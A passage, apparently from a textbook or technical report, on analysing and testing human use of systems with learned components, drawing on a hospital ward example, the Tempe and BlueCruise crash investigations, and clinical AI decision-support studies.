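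The rules describe what can happen but not how often. They are least informative about the learned component, because an accurate rule for it has to allow any input, even a correct one, to produce any kind of wrong output. Most of the useful content is in the rows for the threshold and the filter, which are programmed rather than learned. The nurse's row is even cruder, because nurses do visit patients whose rows on the screen look normal.

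### Control loops and the user's beliefs

The ward's chain is a loop, because a nurse who sees a normal row may take fewer readings from that patient. The model then works from older data and becomes more likely to miss a change. FPTC can handle loops by applying its rules until no new failure types appear, but it has no way to represent what the nurse believes about the display.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does have one. It builds on STAMP, an accident model by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that treats accidents as failures of control and doesn't require any part to have broken. The analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to avoid. They then draw who controls what, and which feedback each controller gets. On the ward, the nurse controls the patient's care and gets feedback from the display and from her own visits. Next, the analysts ask how each control action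 could be unsafe. For a bedside visit, there are four ways:

- the nurse does not visit a patient who needs help;
- she visits one patient when this means leaving a sicker one alone;
- she visits too late;
- she leaves too soon, before she can tell whether the treatment is working.

Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead a competent nurse to do each of these. Wrong beliefs are a common cause. In their discussion of STAMP, Fayollas and colleagues explain that operators act on a mental model of the automation, and that many accidents can be explained by a difference between that model and what the automation does.

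Suppose a patient's sensor comes loose and the display keeps the last estimate on the screen. The nurse believes that a normal row means the model has assessed her patient recently. In STPA, the analyst asks what feedback would correct her belief, and showing the time of the last reading beside each name would probably be enough. Her belief that a normal row means a healthy patient is harder to correct. The display can't show her the four silent misses in 1,000 patient-shifts, so the hospital would have to find them in later records and tell her.

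Fayollas and colleagues object that a STAMP analysis is very high-level and doesn't reach the details where faults occur, whereas their own method analyses interaction down to single mouse clicks.

### A seven-phase method for system failures and human errors

The method joins two tables that refer to the same task model, which is drawn in a notation called HAMSTERS. Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) is a standard engineering table that lists how each part of a system can fail, the effects of each failure and how serious they are. Human Error Effects and Criticality Analysis (HEECA) does the same for errors in the operator's tasks.

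A HAMSTERS model is a tree in which a goal at the top divides into smaller goals and then into activities. These activities may be perceptive (reading a value), cognitive (analysing or deciding), motor (moving a hand) or performed by the system. Operators between the branches define how tasks are ordered, such as whether one follows another, runs alongside it or interrupts it. The model also records the information each task needs, such as the name of the procedure a user is looking for.

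Fayollas and colleagues demonstrate the method on the control centre for PICARD, a satellite for observing the Sun that the French space agency CNES launched in June 2010. Its controllers watch the satellite's readings and run written procedures from a list on a screen. The seven phases are as follows:

1. Analysts study the work and draw the task model. To start a procedure, a controller searches the list, decides on an entry, selects it with the mouse and presses a start button.
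2. They filter the model, taking the system's tasks for FMECA and the human tasks for HEECA.
3. They work out what could go wrong in each task, its effects and its criticality.
4. They list each activity with its criticality, together with the extra tasks that recovery would need.
5. They build enriched task models, which contain the failures, the errors and the recovery tasks.
6. They assess how these additions affect the operators' performance and the mission.
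7. They propose changes to the system or to the tasks, and go round again if the effects are still unacceptable.

In phase 3, the analysts separate the visible wrong action from its cause. The type of task narrows the possible causes. A perceptive task can involve perceptual confusion, in which one thing looks like another, while a decision can involve overconfidence or applying a good rule in the wrong case. On PICARD, some procedures have names that differ by only a few characters, so a controller can select the wrong one and believe it is right. This error is rated critical in the HEECA table because it may delay the mission.

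Martinie and Palanque, in *Fine Grain Modeling of Task Deviations*, trace the consequences of a different PICARD error. When the mechanism that drives the satellite's solar array fails, an operator switches on a backup, which starts to rotate. The system then prompts her to choose whether to stop the rotation. She compares the current position with the target, decides, and presses YES or NO. If she decides to stop the rotation but slips and presses NO, she must realise that it has not stopped, monitor the position until it is correct again, wait for the next prompt and answer it.

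Martinie and Palanque count at least nine extra activities caused by this slip, and more if the operator has to check the position several times. She also has to remember the current and target positions for longer. They conclude that the slip could be fatal for the mission, because the satellite may already be short of power after its solar array failed. They counted the activities in a diagram and did not time operators, but designers can still use such counts to compare two screen designs before building either.

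### The method on the ward

The method was not made for learned components. The system faults that Fayollas and colleagues review are mistakes in programming and hardware upsets such as those from cosmic radiation. To use it on the ward, an analyst can treat "estimate the risk" as a system task with two failure modes in the FMECA table, a silent miss and a false alarm. The enriched task model then needs these additions:

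| | False alarm | Silent miss |
|---|---|---|
| What starts detection | The alert itself | Something other than the display, such as a routine round or a relative's call |
| Detection tasks | Interrupt current work and remember where it stopped; walk to the bed; measure vital signs; judge that the patient is well | Notice that the patient looks ill; measure vital signs; compare them with the normal row; judge that the row is wrong |
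| Recovery tasks | Clear the alert; record the check; resume the interrupted work | Call the doctor; begin treatment; mark the patient by hand so that colleagues ignore the row; report the miss |

Each false alert adds seven tasks. At the rate in the earlier table, 98 false alerts in about 13 days, the ward has roughly 50 extra tasks a day. The interruptions may matter more than the time. The method includes forgetting a step after an interruption among the causes of error for motor and cognitive tasks. A nurse who leaves a half-prepared dose to check a healthy patient may skip a step on returning and harm someone whom the model assessed correctly. An analyst who considered only the patient with the false alert would rate the failure as harmless.

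No task at the display can start the recovery from a silent miss, whereas the PICARD operator could see that the array was still turning. If nurses visit every patient every four hours regardless of the display, a patient who starts to deteriorate at a random moment waits two hours on average for the next visit. If the hospital relies on the display and cuts the rounds to one every eight hours, the average wait rises to four hours. The enriched model therefore leads to the requirement that the rounds not depend on the display. A task model cannot show how likely a nurse is to notice during a visit that a patient is ill.

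### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Classifiers in such cars are usually learned, but the output of a hand-programmed classifier would reach the operator in much the same way.

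The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
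| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where the woman had been, which would have shown her moving across the road. It therefore treated her as a stationary object, or as a vehicle or bicycle that would follow its lane. Because the predicted path was wrong, the software detected the danger late.

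The software recognised the emergency about 0.9 seconds too late for the car to stop. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and the build-up of braking to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without slowing. A correct prediction within about three and a half seconds of the first detection would therefore have let the car stop in time.

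The system then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her that the pause had begun. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before the collision. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

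The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. That seems right, but Uber had made the operator its main protection in an emergency and gave her almost no information about one. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and may well have come to believe that the car could manage.

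The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, so an FMECA limited to broken parts would not have covered the sequence. Uber's system switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking when it took control. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

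Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is weak evidence about how the software would handle other unusual cases, because the estimate was Uber's own and concerned a crash its engineers had already studied in detail.

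### Two hands-free crashes, reported in 2026

A more recent NTSB investigation, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers two 2024 crashes of Ford cars using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver supervises. In San Antonio, Texas, one of the Fords hit a stationary Honda at night at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered away.

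A camera tracked the driver's eyes, and its software alerted him if he looked away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. His glances at the road totalled at most 0.4 seconds. The system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. Any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more restarted the five-second timer, so a driver could watch the road for about 4% of the time and never trigger a warning.

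The gaze detector seems to have worked, since the system's record shows where he was looking. The failure arose in the rule that turned correct gaze readings into a judgement about attention. Testing the detector on thousands of labelled photographs of faces would not have revealed this failure.

The car could also fail to respond to a stationary vehicle ahead. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because at long range it might brake for a sign or a bridge. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it needed high confidence from radar and camera together. Ford told investigators that it would not expect systems of that generation to reach this confidence in such conditions. The driver therefore gets no sign of an uncertain detection, whereas the ward's red bell presents a weak guess as a fact.

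Ford's spokesperson pointed out that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Even without a defect, an STPA analyst would look for what the driver believed and what could have corrected him. According to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, the NTSB's vice chair, Michael Graham, complained that carmakers tell drivers about the systems' trouble with stationary objects only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read in full. The NTSB also found that Ford's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

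### Finding the component to fix

It is hard for engineers to find which component caused a failure when each one works on the output of the one before. In the San Antonio crash, investigators could not even establish whether the car's sensors had detected the Honda, because the module that should have recorded this had saved no data about the crash.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied the problem in a system that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it recognised, a language model generated up to 500 candidate captions from those words without access to the image, and a reranker chose the best. All three components contributed to one error, in which the caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a fairly low score, the language model had built an implausible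 sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence.

Instead of assigning blame, Nushi and colleagues measured what a repair would achieve. They paid people online to correct one component's output by hand, fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components and had people judge the new caption. On 1,000 images the results were:

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
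|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most, but improving the reranker did. Some corrections made the result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, people removed a wrongly detected computer from the word list. The language model then assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead. A later component may also have been tuned to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, so that correcting the earlier one leaves the later one compensating for mistakes that no longer occur.

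The full set of corrections cost $1,850, much less than improving the wrong component would. But the method requires components whose outputs people can read and correct, and it does not handle loops. A single network that captions a photograph directly has no intermediate word list to correct. The ward has a loop through the nurse, and once she has seen the first alert, no one can rerun her decision as if she had seen only the corrected one.

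Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash used the same kind of substitution, replacing one part of the system and calculating what would have followed. Such tests can identify more than one change that would have prevented an accident. In Tempe, a stable classification, a retained tracking history, Volvo's automatic braking or an attentive operator might each have been enough to save the woman. Engineers can then choose the repair that would prevent the most other accidents, even if a different part seems more at fault in this one.

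### Limits of analysis by hand

Martinie and Palanque acknowledge that they did their analysis informally and by hand, using software only to draw and simulate the task models. Even a modest task model with 30 activities and ten possible errors for each gives 300 rows to assess, and considering those errors in pairs adds 44,850 combinations. Yet combinations matter, because the death in Tempe resulted from an unstable classification, a programmed pause, disabled brakes and a distracted operator occurring together.

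Programs can do part of this analysis. Martinie and Palanque cite work by Bolton and Bass, who generate erroneous human behaviour from a task model and then check whether it endangers the system, using a model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach. This covers far more combinations than a person could, but only those that the model allows. The modeller must either let a learned component output anything at any time, which tends to produce many alarming but improbable scenarios, or restrict it to the failures that somebody thought of.

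A hand-made table can also become outdated when the model is retrained, because retraining can change which patients the model misses. If the new version misses mostly young patients after routine surgery, whom nurses visit least, the row "misses a deteriorating patient" still applies but needs a higher criticality rating. Nothing in the task model or on the screen would have changed to prompt a review.

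Still, the rules that did the most damage in the two crashes were ordinary design decisions. Designers chose to discard an object's history whenever its classification changed, and to reset a timer whenever the driver glanced up for a fifth of a second. An analyst could have questioned both rules on paper before either car was on the road, by asking what the next component would receive if the classification kept changing or the driver kept glancing up.

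## Measuring usability when the system is sometimes wrong

A task model shows that nothing on the ward display prompts a nurse to recover from a silent miss, but finding out how often nurses recover anyway requires watching them at work. Testers often report the result as a single success rate, which is misleading here because the component is right on most demands and those demands are easy.

The hospital could compare its current display with a new design that puts a green tick on every normal row and lets a nurse clear an alert with one press. In addition to the 1,000 patient-shifts in the earlier table, there are 50 on which the model abstains because readings are missing, and the row shows "no estimate". Success means that a deteriorating patient gets help in time, that a nurse returns safely to her work after a false alert, or that she takes the missing readings herself when the model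 abstains.

| What the component did | Demands | Successes, old design | Successes, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: true alert | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Right: normal row, patient well | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| Wrong: false alert | 98 | 94 | 98 |
| Wrong: silent miss | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Abstained | 50 | 45 | 47 |
| Total | 1,050 | 1,038 (98.9%) | 1,042 (99.2%) |

The green tick in the new design reassured nurses about patients the model missed. Of the 20 deteriorating patients for whom the model gave an answer, 17 got help in time under the old design and 15 under the new one. The new design still has the better average because six small gains elsewhere outweigh this drop.

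Average times can mislead in the same way. Nurses spend less time on a silent miss when they overlook it than when they catch it, so a design that makes them overlook more misses will look more efficient. Testers therefore need to report effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately for demands on which the component was right, those on which it was wrong, and those on which it abstained.

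*Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* found a similar gap in an assistant based on a large language model (LLM) in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, and the assistant's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them. It also gave actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and in 67 of those the advice appeared in the final notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the high average hid this harm, but adds that follow-up found no patient who suffered from it. For usability, 67 out of 115 is the more useful figure because it describes what happened when the assistant was wrong.

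*Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018) reviews studies of 19 systems that learn from their users. Some studies focused on the algorithm and others on the interaction, but only a few closely examined how well the person and the machine worked together.

### What questionnaires can show

The System Usability Scale is probably the best-known usability questionnaire. Users rate their agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and a simple formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. It can show that nurses find one display more cumbersome than another, which matters because people tend to work around tools they dislike.

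A usability scale can't show whether users' trust in the system is deserved, because ratings don't reflect errors that users never notice. For a nurse who looks after eight patients a shift and works 15 shifts a month, the system silently misses about one patient every two months, so she may well agree that she felt very confident using it. The scale also covers the system as a whole, so evaluators can't separate ratings for correct outputs from ratings for incorrect ones. They can do this if they ask a single question about ease and confidence after each test scenario.

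Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015) used questions of this kind in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*. In a simulation, 35 airline pilots acted as ground staff helping a lone pilot in difficulty, using a NASA program that ranked possible landing sites by risk. After each trial they answered questions about the program, which gave 210 responses per question. On 60% of trials they agreed or strongly agreed that the program had eased the burden of the emergency.

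But the procedure required pilots to choose the program's top recommendation in the end. Dao and colleagues count it as a sign of effectiveness that nobody changed the recommended route on 74% of trials, yet this figure partly measures whether pilots followed the procedure. The results also don't separate good recommendations from poor ones. Pilots may well have liked the program for good reasons, but their ratings don't show whether they would have rejected a bad airport.

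### From risk analysis to test scenarios

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering of medical devices, distinguishes formative from summative evaluation. Designers use formative evaluation to find weaknesses while they can still change the interface. Summative evaluation provides evidence that the intended users can use the finished interface safely.

Both depend on a use-related risk analysis, a table of what users do, how each task could go wrong and what harm could follow. It resembles the HEECA table of human errors, but testers use it to choose what to test. With a learned component, they need to consider each task with the component right, wrong and abstaining. For the ward, the main entries might be these:

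| The row shows | The patient is | Task | Possible use error | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Deteriorating | Go to the bedside | Dismisses the alert after many false ones | Late treatment |
| Alert | Well | Resume interrupted work | Skips a step in preparing a drug | Wrong dose for someone else |
| Normal | Deteriorating | Notice the illness on a routine visit | Believes the row over the patient's appearance | No treatment |
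| "No estimate" | Either | Take readings by hand | Reads the row as normal | Late treatment |

Testers then pick the critical tasks, those where a use error could cause serious harm. They should pick by severity rather than frequency, because picking by frequency would leave out the silent miss. Sorting the patient list by name is a frequent task, but probably not a critical one.

Each critical task needs a scenario that makes it necessary, and ordinary use won't produce enough of these scenarios. Suppose a test session covers 30 patient-shifts, with events occurring at their natural rates. On average, it will contain about three false alerts, half a true alert and 0.12 silent misses. Nearly nine sessions in ten would have no silent miss at all, and the hospital would need about 125 sessions to observe 15. Testers therefore have to inject errors by making the display wrong on purpose.

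Injecting errors changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Three silent misses in 30 patient-shifts is 25 times the natural rate, and a nurse who spots one will start checking the other patients. Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto, in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, suggest deliberately showing people errors to make them suspicious. That may be sensible when they are looking for faults in a model, but it spoils a test of how nurses behave on an ordinary night.

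A tester can reduce the problem by injecting only one silent miss per nurse, late in the session, after a long run of correct rows. If the test needs several misses, the first is worth analyzing separately, because the nurse did not yet suspect the system when she saw it. With one miss per nurse, the sample is small. If 9 of 15 nurses notice their miss, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 84%. Because participants know they are being watched, 60% is more likely to overestimate the detection rate on the ward than to underestimate it.

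The injected errors should be mistakes the model has really made, for instance when replaying recorded shifts with known outcomes, because invented errors tend to be too obvious. Some nurses should also see the same patients without any display. If few of them recognise a patient's condition, then missing it with the display is only weak evidence of a problem with the interface.

Testers should measure at least three things in each scenario. Detection is whether the nurse realises that something is wrong, and how long that takes. Time to recover runs from that moment until the patient is getting the right care. The final outcome is what happens to the patient, or to the half-prepared drug. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the others. For example, a nurse may detect a miss within minutes but find no way to mark the row as wrong, so the next shift trusts it.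 Interviews afterwards help testers distinguish nurses who realised the display was wrong from those who happened to visit the patient for another reason.

In a formative test of the ward display, five nurses and a rough prototype may be enough to discover that "no estimate" looks too much like "normal". The designers then change the wording and test again. A summative test uses the final interface and nurses like those who will work with it. The nurses have had their normal training and get no help from the tester. If the system has a learned component, the summative test should also use the final model, because retraining may require different scenarios.

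### How many participants

Fifteen people from each user group is a common size for a summative test. If a usability problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 participants reveal it | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

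A summative test with 15 participants is good at finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If none of the 15 encounters a particular problem, it could still affect up to 18% of users, at 95% confidence. A test that finds no problems is evidence that the interface has no glaring defect, but nobody should quote the result as a failure rate.

The formula also assumes that every participant encounters the situation where the problem can occur. Suppose that 10% of nurses would misread a screen during a silent miss. At natural rates, only about 11% of sessions contain a silent miss, so the chance of seeing the problem in 15 sessions is about 16%. Injecting a silent miss into every session raises that chance to 79%, which is a larger gain than recruiting a few extra nurses would give.

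### Wizards who imitate a model

Designers often want to test an interface before anyone has trained the model. They can do this with a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people ("wizards") do the work of key system components while participants believe a machine is doing it (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020, *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*). Wizards can make mistakes on purpose, but *Wizard of Errors* (Jansen and Colombo, 2022) cites a review in which only 3.7% of such studies in human-robot interaction included deliberate errors.

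Jansen and Colombo built a web tool to encourage wizards to make errors. The wizard picks the correct answer from a list, and the tool offers four kinds of wrong one:

- a segmentation error, where the system looks at the wrong part of the scene;
- a similarity error, such as taking sugar for salt;
- a wild error, such as taking sugar for a carrot;
- no recognition at all.

The wizard also sets a confidence score and sees how the running accuracy compares with a target.

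Ten design students, all with some experience of machine learning, watched a video of 12 ingredients being added to bowls on a smart kitchen counter. They played the part of the counter's image recogniser, first with a target accuracy of 50% and then with 70%. They averaged 59% and 69%, so at first they were reluctant to make enough errors. Only three of the 240 predictions were wild errors. One student said it would feel odd to fail to recognise something she knew. The students also projected their own ignorance onto the machine. They got 85% of the predictions for coconut oil wrong, against about 32% for the other ingredients.

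The students gave higher confidence scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, and some expected the model to be able to detect its own mistakes. Real models can be just as confident when they are wrong. A wizard who assigns scores this way would make a confidence display look more useful than it is, because users could spot errors by their low scores. The preference for similarity errors probably has the opposite effect, since salt labelled as sugar is easier to overlook than salt labelled as a carrot.

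Jansen and Colombo call these results preliminary, and no actual users took part. Still, their proposed remedy seems right. The wizard identifies the correct answer, and the software randomizes when and how the system gets it wrong. But the wizard must know the correct answer, and nobody on the ward can tell at the start of a shift which patients will deteriorate. The hospital would therefore have to use recorded cases even for an early prototype.

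### Wrong advice on chest radiographs

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, injected errors and varied the interface in the same experiment. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI on the first occasion, but on the other three they saw the label "normal" or "abnormal" beside each image. They believed that an AI program had produced the labels, but one of the researchers had chosen them all, and 12 of the 90 were wrong.

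The answers were identical on all three occasions, but the presentation differed. In one version the radiologists heard that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the third it stayed in the file and a box marked the suspicious area on images labelled abnormal. On the 12 images with wrong answers, the radiologists made these errors:

| | Missed cancers (4 images wrongly called normal) | Unneeded follow-up (8 images wrongly called abnormal) |
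|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the AI was right, the radiologists did better with it than without it. A single accuracy figure would have combined this benefit with the harm shown in the table.

Wrong answers do large damage in every version, but the differences between versions are much less certain. One radiologist saw through the cover story, so the analysis includes only five. With four images each, there are 20 readings per version for missed cancers, and the gap between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three readings. The version with the box also always came last, after the radiologists had read the images three times.

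The box's effect is also puzzling because the box appeared only on images that the AI called abnormal, so radiologists never saw one on the four cancers the AI missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, which left more attention for the images without one. That may be right, but practice could also explain the effect. A larger study that varied the order of the versions could settle the question.

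Whether the AI's result was kept or deleted made a small difference to unneeded follow-up, even though this isn't a feature of the screen. The researchers think people are less willing to disagree with an AI when there is a record of the disagreement. Nobody could sue or discipline the radiologists in the experiment, so a real record might well have a larger effect. A summative test that reproduced the screen but not the hospital's rules about records would miss this.

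### The Penda Health study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a long series of interface changes and a large test of the result. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to an LLM during the visit to check for mistakes. The tool shows green if it finds no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.

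An earlier version answered only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda made the new one run by itself, and testing then exposed one problem after another:

- Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back, so the tool now runs whenever she leaves an important field.
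- Acknowledging one red alert set off a check of the next, unfinished field, which produced another red alert.
- Red alerts for gaps in the patient's history were reasonable but far too frequent, so Penda relaxed the threshold.
- When the tool had no concerns it showed nothing, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added a green tick.
- Many simultaneous requests slowed the tool down. Nobody saw this until staff watched clinicians at work in the clinics, after which engineers got the average response below three seconds.

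The green tick solved an efficiency problem, but the same feature caused the harm in the invented comparison of ward displays. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last response on diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last response on treatment was green. Many of these errors are debatable, since pairs of physicians agreed only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained one. Still, a tick clearly doesn't mean that a visit is free of errors. Korom and colleagues did not test whether clinicians overlook more errors with the tick than without it.

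Penda then gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic, 57 people in all. For their 49 colleagues it ran invisibly, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. The study covered almost 40,000 visits from late January to mid-April 2025, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which group each came from.

During the first month, clinicians with the tool ended a visit with an unresolved red alert nearly as often as those who couldn't see the alerts, in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda improved the tool's reliability and then began an active rollout. Respected colleagues coached the others, managers tracked how often each clinician left alerts unresolved, and each clinician learned how she ranked against her peers. The rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in errors, relative to clinicians without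 the tool, changed as follows:

| Type of error | First month | With active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active rollout, which probably did help. But over the same weeks the tool also became faster, its prompts improved and clinicians gained practice. The study randomised which clinicians had the tool, but not the comparison between the two periods. Separating the effects of coaching and speed would have required giving some clinicians only one of them.

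The measures also need careful interpretation, because physicians rated notes, not patients, and the tool prompts clinicians to write longer notes. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) describes this effect in ophthalmology, where a busy doctor who sees a complete plan may write down steps she already intended, so revisions are better evidence of interaction than of improved decisions. Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

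Of the 57 clinicians surveyed, 36 responded, and all 36 said the tool improved the quality of their care. Some complained of alert fatigue and changing advice, and one said that it "improves quality but also can mislead". The safety reports state that, during the first month, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had raised several red alerts. The component's output was right, but red alerts did not appear reliably on the screen at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

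Counting unresolved red alerts is convenient, but it measures agreement with the tool, and a clinician can improve her ranking by accepting a bad alert. In a randomised trial of the same tool, published in 2026 by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. They rated 918 as wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. A hospital that tracks adherence should therefore aim for a high rate on the 918 and a low rate on the 42, rather than a single overall rate. Reviewing only red alerts also misses the visits where the tool showed green but should have raised an alert.

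The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which is closer to what patients care about than the quality of notes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial showed no clear effect. The notes were better on every measure, and if Penda had measured only documentation, the tool would have looked like a clear success. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool may not always add the three minutes seen in the earlier study.

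Patient satisfaction was no guide either. Scores were the same in both arms of the trial. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because some had wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got one.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the problems with notes. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then judged the plans without knowing which ones were written with the LLM's help, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Because the physicians had just seen the patients, a longer note was unlikely to mislead them. Comparing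 each patient's plans before and after feedback also shows what the feedback changed, although drafting a plan first may make health workers think harder than they would in ordinary use.

### Explanations and confidence displays

People who find a component's output puzzling tend to ask for reasons, as the pilots in NASA's simulation did repeatedly. On 27% of trials they apparently did not understand why the program ranked its top airport first, and one complained that it gave no reason for passing over the closest one. Such requests are good evidence that users feel something is missing, but weaker evidence that explanations would improve their decisions, so an explanation needs testing like any other part of the interface.

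An explanation should at least suit the way its users work. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) watched child welfare screeners in a Colorado county decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A model gave the screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 without reasons, so they had little to go on when they disagreed with it. They already spent much of their five to ten minutes per case weighing factors that raised or lowered the risk. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation and considered a list of how much each factor contributed to the score the most useful, which closely fits how the screeners already worked. They evaluated the tool with 12 non-experts and 13 screeners, and also observed that explanations can themselves cause cognitive biases.

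A ward nurse has only seconds to read the same list, so it might be useless to her. *Challenges for operationalizing XAI in Critical Interactive Systems* (Martinie, 2021) makes a related point about cockpits and satellite control, where trained users carry out predefined tasks. The component's behaviour has to be consistent with those tasks and transparent to both certifiers and users. An explanation that satisfies a certifier could easily be too long for a pilot.

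Explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Bracamonte and colleagues warn that explanations and accuracy figures can cause over-trust. Suppose a user chooses between two options, and the component is right on 90% of demands. Without explanations, she follows 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, she follows 90% and 60%. Her overall share of correct decisions rises from 78% to 85%, but on the demands where the component is wrong, it falls from 60% to 40%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful the extra mistakes are.

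For the 91-year-old woman with an infection, the display might give "no fever, normal pulse" as the reason for its low estimate. A tired nurse could find that reassuring, while an experienced one might remember that very old people often have infections without fever, and go to check on her. The hospital could learn which reaction is more common only from a test that includes real silent misses. Because explanations usually appear only with alerts, the test would also need to show them on normal rows.

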